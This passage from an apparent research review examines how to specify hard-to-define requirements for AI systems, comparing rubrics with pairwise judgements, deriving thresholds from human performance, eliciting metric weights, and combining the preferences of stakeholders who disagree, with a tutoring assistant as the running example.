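Individual comparisons were only moderately accurate, but pooling them made the overall judgement more reliable. There were about 17 comparisons for each task and pair of levels. If each had an independent 66.9% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling did not make up for the rubrics' weaknesses, because averaging scores reduces random error but cannot recover differences in quality that the criteria miss. Documents from two different levels received the same points on a criterion in about three-quarters of cases.

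In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities the researchers had varied, mostly completeness. Those items could show that a document covered a point, but not how well it did so.

Eight judge models also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89.0% of comparisons, but in only 46.5% of pairs when it used rubric scores. Penalties were part of the problem with GPT-5.4's scores. The rubrics deducted points for each occurrence of a fault, and better documents lost more points than worse ones, perhaps because they were longer. When the deductions were removed, GPT-5.4 scored the "excellent" documents above the "intermediate" ones in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing them made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

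### How much of the advantage was length

The higher-level document was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer who always picked the longer one would have appeared almost perfect. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. The "excellent" document stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the other one to be longer. The lawyers' preference for the "excellent" document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

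Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length, *L*, from everything else, *Q*, by assuming that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it:

0.703 = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*

0.437 = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*.

This gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*, so about 66% of the original advantage over guessing was associated with length. With equal lengths, the lawyers would have preferred the "excellent" document about 57% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for *Q* of 0.7 to 13.2 points.

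Preferring longer documents is not always a bias, since they may cover more exceptions. Rewriting may also have improved the weaker documents. But the result makes the headline gap between comparisons and rubrics much less impressive. The length test covered only comparisons, so it doesn't show how the rubrics would have done on the same rewritten documents.

The study gives weaker evidence about requirements that experts cannot articulate than its main figures suggest. Lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in 55.7% of comparisons and 50.6% of rubric judgements, a gap of 5 points. For those with four to seven years, the figures were 74.3% and 55.5%, a gap of 19 points. If comparisons worked because they captured tacit expertise, the most experienced lawyers should gain most from them. The groups are small, but this pattern fits better with comparison simply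 being easier, or with junior lawyers giving more weight to length.

Experts had also written these rubrics in advance, without seeing the documents or anyone's choices. The study therefore shows that carefully written criteria can miss differences that people notice, but it did not test criteria derived from comparisons. Researchers could test such criteria on the study's data by deriving a rubric from some of the lawyers' choices and checking whether it predicts the rest.

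### Whether a list can hold the judgement

Supporters of rubrics value being able to see what they are rewarding. Chen and colleagues argue that a single score does not show why an output did well, while separate criteria show what to improve. Jia and colleagues add that experts can correct a written guideline without retraining the judge. If the teacher finds "uses formal language" in a rubric derived from her choices, she can delete it, but she would have no comparable way to remove that preference from a reward model.

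Critics reply that a list of criteria directs attention to what its author could name. Yang and colleagues review education research that found this problem in the marking of essays and other complex work. Spangher and colleagues' results on short stories also support the critics, because written criteria never matched direct learning. The supporters' best answer is that the loss varies by field, as Spangher and colleagues found a smaller loss in journalism and law.

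The result for law is compatible with the lawyers' poor results with rubrics because the two studies measured different things. Spangher and colleagues fitted criteria to existing judgements, whereas the lawyers had to use criteria that other experts had written beforehand. Together, the results suggest that deriving criteria from choices may recover a good deal that experts leave out when they write a list themselves. Cho and colleagues' guidance for tutors, drawn from expert replies, is a small example.

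Criteria derived from choices also inherit whatever was wrong with those choices. Jia and colleagues warn that such criteria can absorb the leanings of particular annotators or models. A reward model has the same problem, but with a rubric the teacher at least has a chance to notice it. She will easily see a bias towards length if the criterion is "is over 40 words long", but not if the language model has called it "explains the idea thoroughly". Padding replies with empty sentences, a test also used on reward models, should expose the bias.

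A developer can use a rubric and a reward model together. Suppose the developer holds back 100 of the teacher's comparisons, and the rubric predicts 74 of them correctly while a reward model predicts 81. The most useful pairs to show the teacher are those that the reward model got right and the rubric got wrong. In some, she may spot a criterion that the developer can add to the rubric. In others, she may see that the reward model was right only because the better reply was longer. If she can say only that the reply she prefers in the remaining pairs sounds more like a good teacher, the developer has a reason to train on the reward model's score as well as the rubric's.

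## Setting measurable limits from human performance

A developer can use a rubric or a reward model to see which version of the tutoring assistant scores higher, but still has to decide what score is good enough, and often can't. Daniel Berry, a requirements engineer at the University of Waterloo, reports in the talk abstract *Origins of RE for AI* that developers can name the measures they use, but not the values those measures must reach. If nobody can define the requirement, the developer can measure how well people do the same task and derive the values from that.

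### How much distortion people tolerate

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets limits from human performance for image recognition. Nobody can define a car or a pedestrian in pixels, but researchers can measure how much frost it takes to stop people recognising a car in a photograph. The method has five steps.

1. Choose distortions that could cause accidents. Hu and colleagues compared 50 distortions from two software libraries with a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They picked eight that represent different hazards: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change.
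2. Measure the visible change. The software's own settings are a poor guide, because the same increase in brightness helps in a dark photograph and hurts in a bright one. The researchers instead used an existing measure of how much visual information survives. Subtracting it from 1 gives a scale from 0, for no visible damage, to 1, for a complete loss of information.
3. Test people. About 2,000 online workers saw each image for a fifth of a second and answered "car" or "not car". For each distortion there were 1,000 pairs of clear and distorted images. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
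4. Find the limit. Sort the answers by visible change and use a statistical test to find the point where people start to do significantly worse.
5. Test the system on images distorted by any amount up to that limit.

Hu and colleagues defined two classes of requirement, each with its own limit.

| Requirement | What the system must do | Limit for frost | Needs correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preservation | Be right about distorted images at least as often as about clear ones | 0.84 | Yes |
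| Prediction-preservation | Keep the label it gave the clear image, at least as often as it does when the distortion is minimal | 0.91 | No |

The limits differ widely between distortions. For correctness, people tolerated a defocus blur of 0.98 but a colour jitter of only 0.48. The limits barely changed when the researchers recalculated them from random subsets of the photographs, but they changed with the type of image. On a set of low-resolution photographs, both frost limits fell to 0.61. A car maker would therefore have to repeat the experiment with images from its own cameras.

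The limits also depend on how the researchers ran the experiment. People given longer than a fifth of a second would probably tolerate more distortion. Collecting more answers would tighten the limits, because the statistical test would detect smaller drops in performance.

None of the 13 image models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but those working on full-size photographs lost at most about half a percentage point of accuracy. ResNet50, a widely used model, lost 0.45 points under random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, a model needed a loss plus 1.645 standard deviations of zero or less, and ResNet50's total was 1.45. The test therefore did not establish whether ResNet50 was reliable. The low-resolution models had clearer problems, losing between 0.8 and 8 points.

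A developer could try something similar with the tutoring assistant by adding typing errors to pupils' messages. The limit would be the share of altered characters at which teachers stop recognising the pupil's mistake. That share is a crude measure of change, because misspelling "denominator" hardly matters but changing 2/5 to 2/6 creates a different mistake.

### Systems that are poor on clear images

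Correctness-preservation compares a system only with itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model passes because it is right about one in three clear images and one in three brightened ones. A model that is right about 99% of clear images and 98% of frosted ones would fail. Prediction-preservation has a similar weakness, since a program that always answers "car" passes by never changing its label.

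Hu and colleagues set out to specify only reliability, which they treat as one part of correctness. That scope is reasonable, but a developer who uses their limits must also set a minimum accuracy on clear images.

Members of the same group later compared systems with people directly. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, plotted accuracy against visible change, with one curve for people and one for each network. A network's score is

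1 − (area where people's curve is above the network's ÷ total area under people's curve).

Suppose people are right 90% of the time at every level of distortion and a network is right 60% of the time. The network would pass the earlier test because distortion doesn't make it worse, but here it scores 1 − 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67. A score of 1 means the network is at least as accurate as the average person at every level. Doing better than people at one level cannot make up for doing worse at another, because the formula counts only the areas where people are ahead.

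The study had 7,718 participants and covered 21 networks, 14 distortions and 16 object categories. No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. With one common kind of random noise, the best three networks beat people only when the visible change was above 0.85.

Shen and colleagues then retrained two networks on about 12,000 distorted images. The accuracy score of one, a standard ResNet-50, rose from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost and from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur. Since the training and test images had the same kinds of distortion, the gains may not extend to other kinds.

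People's results were statistically indistinguishable across four kinds of noise, and across five kinds of blur. A developer can therefore measure people once for each group, but still needs to test the system on every distortion, because most networks performed better on one kind of noise than on another that looks the same to people.

### Measures, thresholds and context

Berry (2022), in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a general way to specify tasks that nobody can define. A specification consists of the measures used to evaluate the system, the values they must reach, and the facts about the system's context that justify those values.

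Berry's example is software that finds images containing stop signs. It searches 1,000 images, of which 200 contain a sign, and returns 400, of which 190 contain one. Its recall, the share of sign-containing images that it returns, is 190 ÷ 200, or 95%. Its precision, the share of returned images that contain a sign, is 190 ÷ 400, or 47.5%. Whether these figures are acceptable depends on what the software is for.

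| | Collecting images to train another system | Spotting signs in a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a false alarm | Someone removes the image later | The car brakes for no reason, and the car behind may hit it |
| Is a precision of 47.5% acceptable? | Yes, if checking 400 images takes less time than searching 1,000 | No |
| Standard to meet | Recall at least as good as people's, once someone has checked the output | Recall and precision both at least as good as people's |

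To find people's recall and precision, Berry suggests scoring the answers of each expert who labels the test images against the final labels, then using the averages as the thresholds. Berry guesses that people would reach about 99% on stop signs, but says somebody should test this. If the guess is right, the software is not good enough even for collecting training images. People who check its output can remove false alarms, but they never see the ten signs it missed, so checking cannot raise recall above 95%.

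Slides for an earlier talk, *RE for AI* (2021), credit Andreas Vogelsang with suggesting that the minimum, maximum or median of human performance may suit some contexts better than the average. If the tutoring assistant has to alert staff when a pupil may be in danger, a school might reasonably ask it to match the most observant teacher.

Berry argues for using human performance as the standard because accidents also happen when people do the task, and society can accept a system that causes no more. If a system for a life-critical task would cause more, Berry would leave the work to people. The argument is weaker where people do the task badly or where no person is available. A pupil doing homework at nine in the evening may have no teacher to ask, so an assistant somewhat worse than a good teacher could still be worth having. Berry treats human performance as one possible standard and leaves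 open what others might be.

With a specification of this kind, an engineer has to measure the system and then judge whether it meets the requirement, whereas in Jackson's lift example an engineer could deduce that the requirement would hold. Berry leaves engineers to judge how to trade recall against precision, and what to do when one measure narrowly misses its threshold.

The trade-off can change the result completely. The slides use a standard formula that combines precision, *P*, and recall, *R*:

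*F* = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* ÷ (β² × *P* + *R*),

where β is how many times as important recall is as precision. The stop-sign software scores 0.63 if β is 1 and 0.91 if β is 5. Somebody has to choose β, and few people could name a figure if asked.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

Metric elicitation works out such a weight from a person's choices. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with the example of a doctor who cannot quantify how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm. The doctor picks the better of two classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), and a search procedure uses the answer to choose the next pair.

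The same method could set the weight for the tutoring assistant's danger alerts. In the simplest version, the teacher's measure of a classifier is

value = *a* × (share of all conversations that are safe and raise no alert) + (1 − *a*) × (share that are dangerous and raise one).

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1, and a miss is (1 − *a*) ÷ *a* times as bad as a false alarm. If the classifier estimates that a conversation has probability *p* of being dangerous, raising an alert has an average score of (1 − *a*)*p*, and staying silent has an average score of *a*(1 − *p*). Raising an alert scores higher whenever *p* is greater than *a*, so the best threshold for alerts is *a*. The developer can therefore find her weight by finding the threshold she likes best.

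Her measure falls steadily as the threshold moves away from *a* in either direction, so a binary search will find *a*. Each question is a choice between two versions of the classifier, with thresholds just below and just above the middle of the remaining range. The version with the lower threshold catches more pupils in danger but raises more false alarms. If the probability estimates are accurate, lowering the threshold slightly from *t* adds about (1 − *t*) ÷ *t* false alarms for each extra pupil caught. The table shows an invented teacher who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so *a* is 0.1.

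| Question | Middle of the range | Extra false alarms per extra pupil caught | Threshold she prefers | Range left for *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Lower | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | Lower | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 7 | Lower | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 15 | Higher | 0.0625 to 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0938 | 9.7 | Higher | 0.0938 to 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.1094 | 8.1 | Lower | 0.0938 to 0.1094 |
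| 7 | 0.1016 | 8.8 | Lower | 0.0938 to 0.1016 |

Each answer halves the range, so after seven consistent answers it is 1/128 of its original width, or 0.78%. The developer now knows that she considers a miss between 8.8 and 9.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio is much less certain when *a* is close to zero. If she had preferred the lower threshold all seven times, *a* would be below 0.0078, and a miss could be 127 times as bad as a false alarm or a million times as bad. That is quite possible for danger alerts, so the developer might need to ask more questions.

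The published procedure is more cautious. It compares classifiers at five points across the range and uses four answers for each halving, so seven halvings take 28 answers. The wider spacing also makes the differences between classifiers easier to see.

### When the answers are inconsistent

Hiranandani and colleagues allow the person to answer wrongly, but only when two classifiers are almost equally good by her own measure. Under this and some milder assumptions, they proved that the error in the weights has a limit that grows with the square root of the largest difference she can misjudge.

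People also make mistakes when the two options clearly differ, and in a binary search an early mistake does the most damage. Suppose the teacher clicks the wrong button on question 1, which leaves a range of 0.5 to 1. She then prefers the lower threshold every time, and the search ends just above 0.5, as if she considered a miss no worse than a false alarm. The same mistake on question 3 would end the search just above 0.125, which treats a miss as about seven times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine.

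The developer can detect a mistake of this kind because all the later answers point in the same direction and the search ends at the edge of the range. The developer can then repeat the question that set that edge. Alternatively, the developer can use Bayesian experimental design, in which later answers can outweigh a mistake.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) were the first to try the method on people, in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. Ten participants, who reported at most some knowledge of healthcare, compared diagrams showing the results of cancer classifiers. Their answers implied that missing a cancer was from 1.8 to 31 times as bad as a false alarm. All ten knew which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, which suggests that the weight was tacit.

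Each person then made 15 more choices between random pairs. The weights predicted 73% to 100% of each person's choices, and at least 87% for nine of the ten people. Ali and colleagues point out that they had no baseline for comparison. Many random pairs may have been easy, and a fixed guess that a miss is ten times as bad might have done almost as well.

The method also needs somebody to decide which measures count. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to include running costs and delays, but tested this extension only on synthetic data. People may also disagree about which measures count. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of a job-matching system, most of the 837 participants preferred performance measures such as precision, while smaller groups preferred measures of fairness.

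### When a measure narrowly misses its threshold

If the school requires the assistant to identify 95% of pupils in danger, a plain threshold treats identifying 94% the same as identifying none. A satisfaction function instead scores each result from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully acceptable).

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Conjecture and Inquiry*, built a tool called IRAP that turns written performance requirements into such functions by questioning the stakeholder. One of their examples is a requirement that software process heart signals at no less than 1,000 Hz. If the stakeholder would tolerate a shortfall of up to 10%, the function is

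- 0 at 900 Hz or below
- (*x* − 900) ÷ 100 between 900 and 1,000 Hz
- 1 at 1,000 Hz or above.

A rate of 950 Hz then scores 0.5. Another stakeholder might tolerate a 50% shortfall, or add another step to the function by setting 1,500 Hz as the ideal.

IRAP starts by drafting a function. One language model classifies the requirement as a minimum, a maximum or an exact value, and another extracts the number. The tool uses a default tolerance of 10%. It then looks up the most similar earlier requirement and makes the same kinds of change that the stakeholder made to that requirement's draft. Finally, it presents up to five rounds of multiple-choice questions. After each round, it adds or removes a point on the function, or moves one slightly.

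Wang and Chen tested IRAP on 93 requirements from real projects against ten other methods, including large language models. Its functions were the closest to the target on every measure in all four collections of requirements, by a factor of up to 40. In the largest collection, its typical error in satisfaction was 0.014, compared with 0.178 for the next-best method. It matched the best results of four general language models with 20% to 59% as many rounds of questions.

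These results show that the questions can steer a function towards a known target. Wang and Chen and their collaborators had agreed on the target functions beforehand, and the engineers answered IRAP's questions with those targets in mind. A real stakeholder has no such target, and Wang and Chen note that stakeholders often don't know their preferences at the start. The comparison also favoured IRAP because at least one of the other methods could not use answers.

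The developer could work with a teacher to draw the function for danger alerts, asking her about particular points on it. The teacher might accept 94% for a trial with staff watching but not for unsupervised use. The school would then need a separate function for each use.

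## Combining the judgements of stakeholders who disagree

So far, one teacher has supplied most of the judgements. A real tutoring assistant has to satisfy many teachers, as well as parents and pupils, and they will not all choose the same replies. Some disagreements are slips, which the developer can average out, but others reflect lasting differences in standards, and an average of those may suit nobody. The developer has to find out which kind the data contains before combining the judgements.

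### Telling error from disagreement

The repeated cases that the developer uses to check for criteria drift also show how consistent each person is. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who had compared chatbot replies to their own questions repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same reply in 68.0% of cases. This rose to 73.9% where they had first called one reply "much better" and fell to 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

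Someone who picks the reply she prefers four times out of five will, when shown the same pair again, match her earlier choice about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Three such people with identical preferences would still split two to one on 48% of pairs. Three judgements per item are therefore too few to separate disagreement from error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which examines labels for hateful and offensive posts, had three labels per post and could not distinguish a real difference in standards from a misreading.

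Repeated pairs provide a baseline for agreement, because two people with the same standard and the same rate of slips should agree with each other about as often as each agrees with herself. If teachers match their own earlier choices 85% of the time but each other's only 60% (invented figures), they are probably applying different standards. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a similar pattern when people rated pairs of replies on a five-point scale. Nobody's repeated rating changed by more than one point, but the correlation between different people's ratings was only 0.45 for meaning, compared with 0.69 for form.

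When different people judge different items, researchers usually measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Yet α for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within groups such as women, conservatives or Black participants. So although the groups differed consistently, a developer could not infer much about someone's ratings from their group.

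Asking for reasons exposes more of the errors. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. Two months later they reviewed all the answers without knowing who had written them. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed answers that people had rejected when reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 after they also used the other reviewers' verdicts. The second rise is partly automatic, because removing answers that colleagues reject increases agreement.

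*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to separate the sources of variation statistically. If some items confuse everyone, there may be one standard that is hard to apply. If the variation follows particular people, or pairs of people who keep accepting each other's answers, there are probably several standards. The result depended on what counted as an error. Errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between people (0.30) when answers were compared with the consensus. When they were compared with each person's own later verdict, errors varied almost entirely between people (1.19, against 0.05 for items).

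Some projects give more influence to people who answer consistently. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant and weights their judgements by how stable their answers are. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that people who rated harm more consistently also rated prompts as more harmful, so weighting by consistency would raise the prompts' overall harm ratings. They also point out that when people read a word such as "helpful" differently, it is better to clarify the question than to build a separate model for each reading.

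### One score for a divided group

Suppose 60% of stakeholders rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A developer has them compare every pair equally often and fits one Bradley-Terry model to all their choices.

| Pair | Share who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

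A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but the model ranks B first because fitting adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. A reply with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so the reply with the most wins must get the highest score. B has 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 wins, and A has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this happens whenever people's choices depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who is choosing. The model then ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an option to each alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives options points by rank. With two points for first place and one for second, B again averages 1.4 and A averages 1.2.

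B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But the rule has the awkward property that its result depends on which other replies the policy happened to generate. Without C in the data, A would have won by 60% to 40%. A's supporters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, since A wins if slightly more than a third of them claim to prefer C to B.

Comparisons also leave out how much each choice matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of applicants have high incomes and value a reply about the grant at 4 and a reply about something else at 5, while the other applicants value them at 10 and 0. The grant reply has the higher average value, 5.2 against 4.0, but loses 80% of comparisons.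 *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses by dividing the best possible average by the one the trained policy achieves, which is 1.3 here if the policy always gives the other reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

The easiest remedy is to look for missing information that explains the disagreement. Perhaps the 60% teach nine-year-olds and the 40% teach fifteen-year-olds. If the developer gives the reward model the pupil's age, it can learn both rankings without conflict. The methods below are for disagreements that such information doesn't explain.

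### Predicting a range of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of one number. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues call mean-and-variance, the model gives each reply an average μ and a spread σ, and predicts

*P*(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) ÷ √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. Training makes people's actual choices as probable as possible. In a second version, called categorical, the model gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

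To measure how much the hidden differences matter, they calculated

*r*² = variance of the average scores ÷ (variance of the average scores + average variance within a reply's scores).

They tested this on Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value showed that the data contained conflicting standards, although the model was not given the standard used for each comparison.

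A developer can use the range to avoid divisive replies. In an invented example, reply A has an average score of 1.0 and a spread of 0.2, and reply B has an average of 1.2 and a spread of 1.5. B has the higher average, but A ranks higher if the developer scores each reply by the value that only 1% of its range falls below, which is 0.5 for A and −2.3 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this cautious scoring on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply.

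| Reward model | Jailbreaks for which it preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy at picking the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, scored by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) likewise found that single-score models treat divisive pairs much like pairs people agree on, while distributional models can identify the divisive replies. But the spread is hard to estimate from comparisons, because doubling every μ and σ in the formula changes no prediction. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) therefore adds rough quality labels, such as good, normal or bad, which an existing reward model or a judge model can supply.

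A range also does not show which opinions the same people hold. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of complete reward functions so that the share of functions favouring a reply matches the share of people who do. For the divided group above, three functions that rank A, B, C and two that rank B, C, A reproduce all three splits exactly. The method does not require data on who made each judgement or which group they belong to. The number of functions needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average error the developer will accept.

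### Choosing a panel

Jury learning requires the developer to state whose judgements count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) applied it to comment toxicity, using 107,620 comments, each rated from 0 to 4 by five people.

1. Train a model to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would rate any comment, from the comment's text, the rater's other ratings and the groups she belongs to.
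2. Fill 12 seats by description, such as six women and six men, or four people from the group a comment is about.
3. For a new comment, draw many juries that fit the description, predict each juror's rating and average the ratings within each jury.
4. Take the median of those averages as the verdict.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives the same answer for everyone. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The standard classifier did worst for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

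Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. In the 16 usable designs, non-White jurors had 2.9 times as many seats as their share of the original ratings would have given them. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions.

For the tutoring assistant, a school might give six jury seats to class teachers, three to teachers of pupils with special needs and three to parents. A model would predict each juror's verdict, so no real parent would have seen the reply. Taking the median protects against errors about a few jurors, but not against consistent errors about parents. The school should therefore show some of the replies to real people and compare their verdicts with the predictions.

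### Models for groups and individuals

A developer can train a separate model for each group, as Ali and colleagues did, instead of reaching one verdict. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White or female participants improved by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points more, on emotional awareness or toxicity, than models trained on ratings from conservative, Black or male participants, respectively. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Part of that gain may come from having more training data, because a majority vote merges about three ratings into one.

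*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built training data for 20 countries from an international survey of values. For 100 respondents per country, language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one they would not. This produced about 500,000 comparisons. Training a separate model for each of five countries reduced the gap between the model's values and the country's, as measured by a different survey, by up to 27.7%. In India, Brazil and Japan, 176 people compared replies to the prompts on which the models differed most, and judged the trained models' replies more typical of their country's values than other models' replies. They were not asked which replies they themselves preferred.

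A model built for a single country may still have to combine the judgements of people who disagree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found that preferences varied widely within every country.

The alternative is a reward model for each person, but few people provide enough comparisons to train one from scratch. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) therefore learns a few reward functions that everybody shares and gives each person her own mixture of them:

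*r*(person) = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*V*ₖ.

The weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. If the shared functions were patience, brevity and rigour, a new teacher's comparisons would only need to show how much of each she wants. The personal models then serve as potential jurors.

Giving a model more facts about a person does not replace learning that person's preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred replies that used their personal details in 38.7% of comparisons and replies written without those details in 41.9%. The rest were ties.

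### Replies that reveal the differences

All these methods can learn about differences between stakeholders only if the assistant's replies reveal them. If the assistant always answers with a hint, comparing its replies will never show that some teachers wanted a worked sum.

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday requests and placed the replies on two scales from research on values, one from traditional to secular and the other from concern with security to self-expression. The models' English replies were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four replies from the same model contained none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security.

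As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values". The share of these sets of four with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one from 30% to 53%. They then fine-tuned models towards each set of values, using GPT-4o to choose the preferred replies. Models tuned on ordinary replies beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those tuned on the varied replies won about 70% to 90% of the time.

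Zhang and colleagues used this technique to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure disagreement on each one. PRISM, an earlier dataset, included 1,500 people from 75 countries, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes, but only one person judged each prompt. For the tutoring assistant, the developer can ask for four replies that differ in how much help they give, and show the same set to at least ten teachers.

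### Agreeing on written principles

People who choose different replies may still agree on general principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. Each statement's score was

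consensus = share of group 1 who agree × share of group 2 who agree.

Suppose group 1 is twice as large as group 2. If 98% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 agree with a statement, its overall support is 89% but its consensus score is 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group agrees with scores 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would pass, even though it has less support overall. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off to keep 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles.

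"Collective Constitutional AI: Aligning a Language Model with Public Input" merged similar statements from members of the public, reworded them as instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and used the resulting list to train a model with Constitutional AI. A second model differed only in using Anthropic's list. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list emphasised impartiality and accessibility for disabled people more. The two models did equally well in language, mathematics and helpfulness, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

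Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well the model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. This is a large gap for tacit requirements. Nearly every teacher would vote for both "be kind" and "make the pupil think", but teachers would disagree about what to do when a pupil is upset and the two principles conflict. Public drafting therefore works best for the part of a requirement that people can state, and comparisons are still needed for the rest.

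*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a form of majority rule. The consensus score limits majority rule, because a large enough group can block a principle it dislikes. But no group can add a principle that the others do not support, and a minority too small to form its own cluster cannot block one.

### One standard or several

One argument for a single standard is consistency. Two pupils in the same class who make the same mistake should not get very different help because their parents hold different views. A single standard also takes less work to test, and a school can explain it.

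The stronger reason is safety, since a requirement to alert staff when a pupil may be in danger should not weaken because one group finds the alerts annoying. The jailbreak results suggest keeping such requirements out of the average, because mixing in judgements of helpfulness made the reward model prefer harmful replies far more often.

The case for several standards is that some requirements matter greatly to a few people and little to everyone else. If 5% of the teachers work with dyslexic pupils and want shorter sentences, they will always be outvoted by colleagues who mildly prefer fuller explanations. More data will not help them, because it only measures the majority's preference more precisely. A separate model, reserved seats on a panel or a written rule for those pupils would preserve their requirement.

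One sensible arrangement fixes the safety limits and the mathematics for everyone and allows variation within them. Where possible, this variation should depend on the pupil's needs rather than on which teacher is asking.

### Who decides whose judgements count

By default, the developer decides whose views the model learns, often without noticing. Recruiting raters, removing inconsistent ones and taking a majority vote all affect this. *Hidden Consensus* cites research that treats the method of combining preferences as an ethical choice rather than a neutral technical step. Gordon and colleagues argue that developers have a responsibility to make this choice explicitly.

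Whoever consults the public still makes part of the decision. Huang and colleagues chose the population, screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, wrote 21 opening statements and set the cut-off. They published these choices so that others could challenge them.

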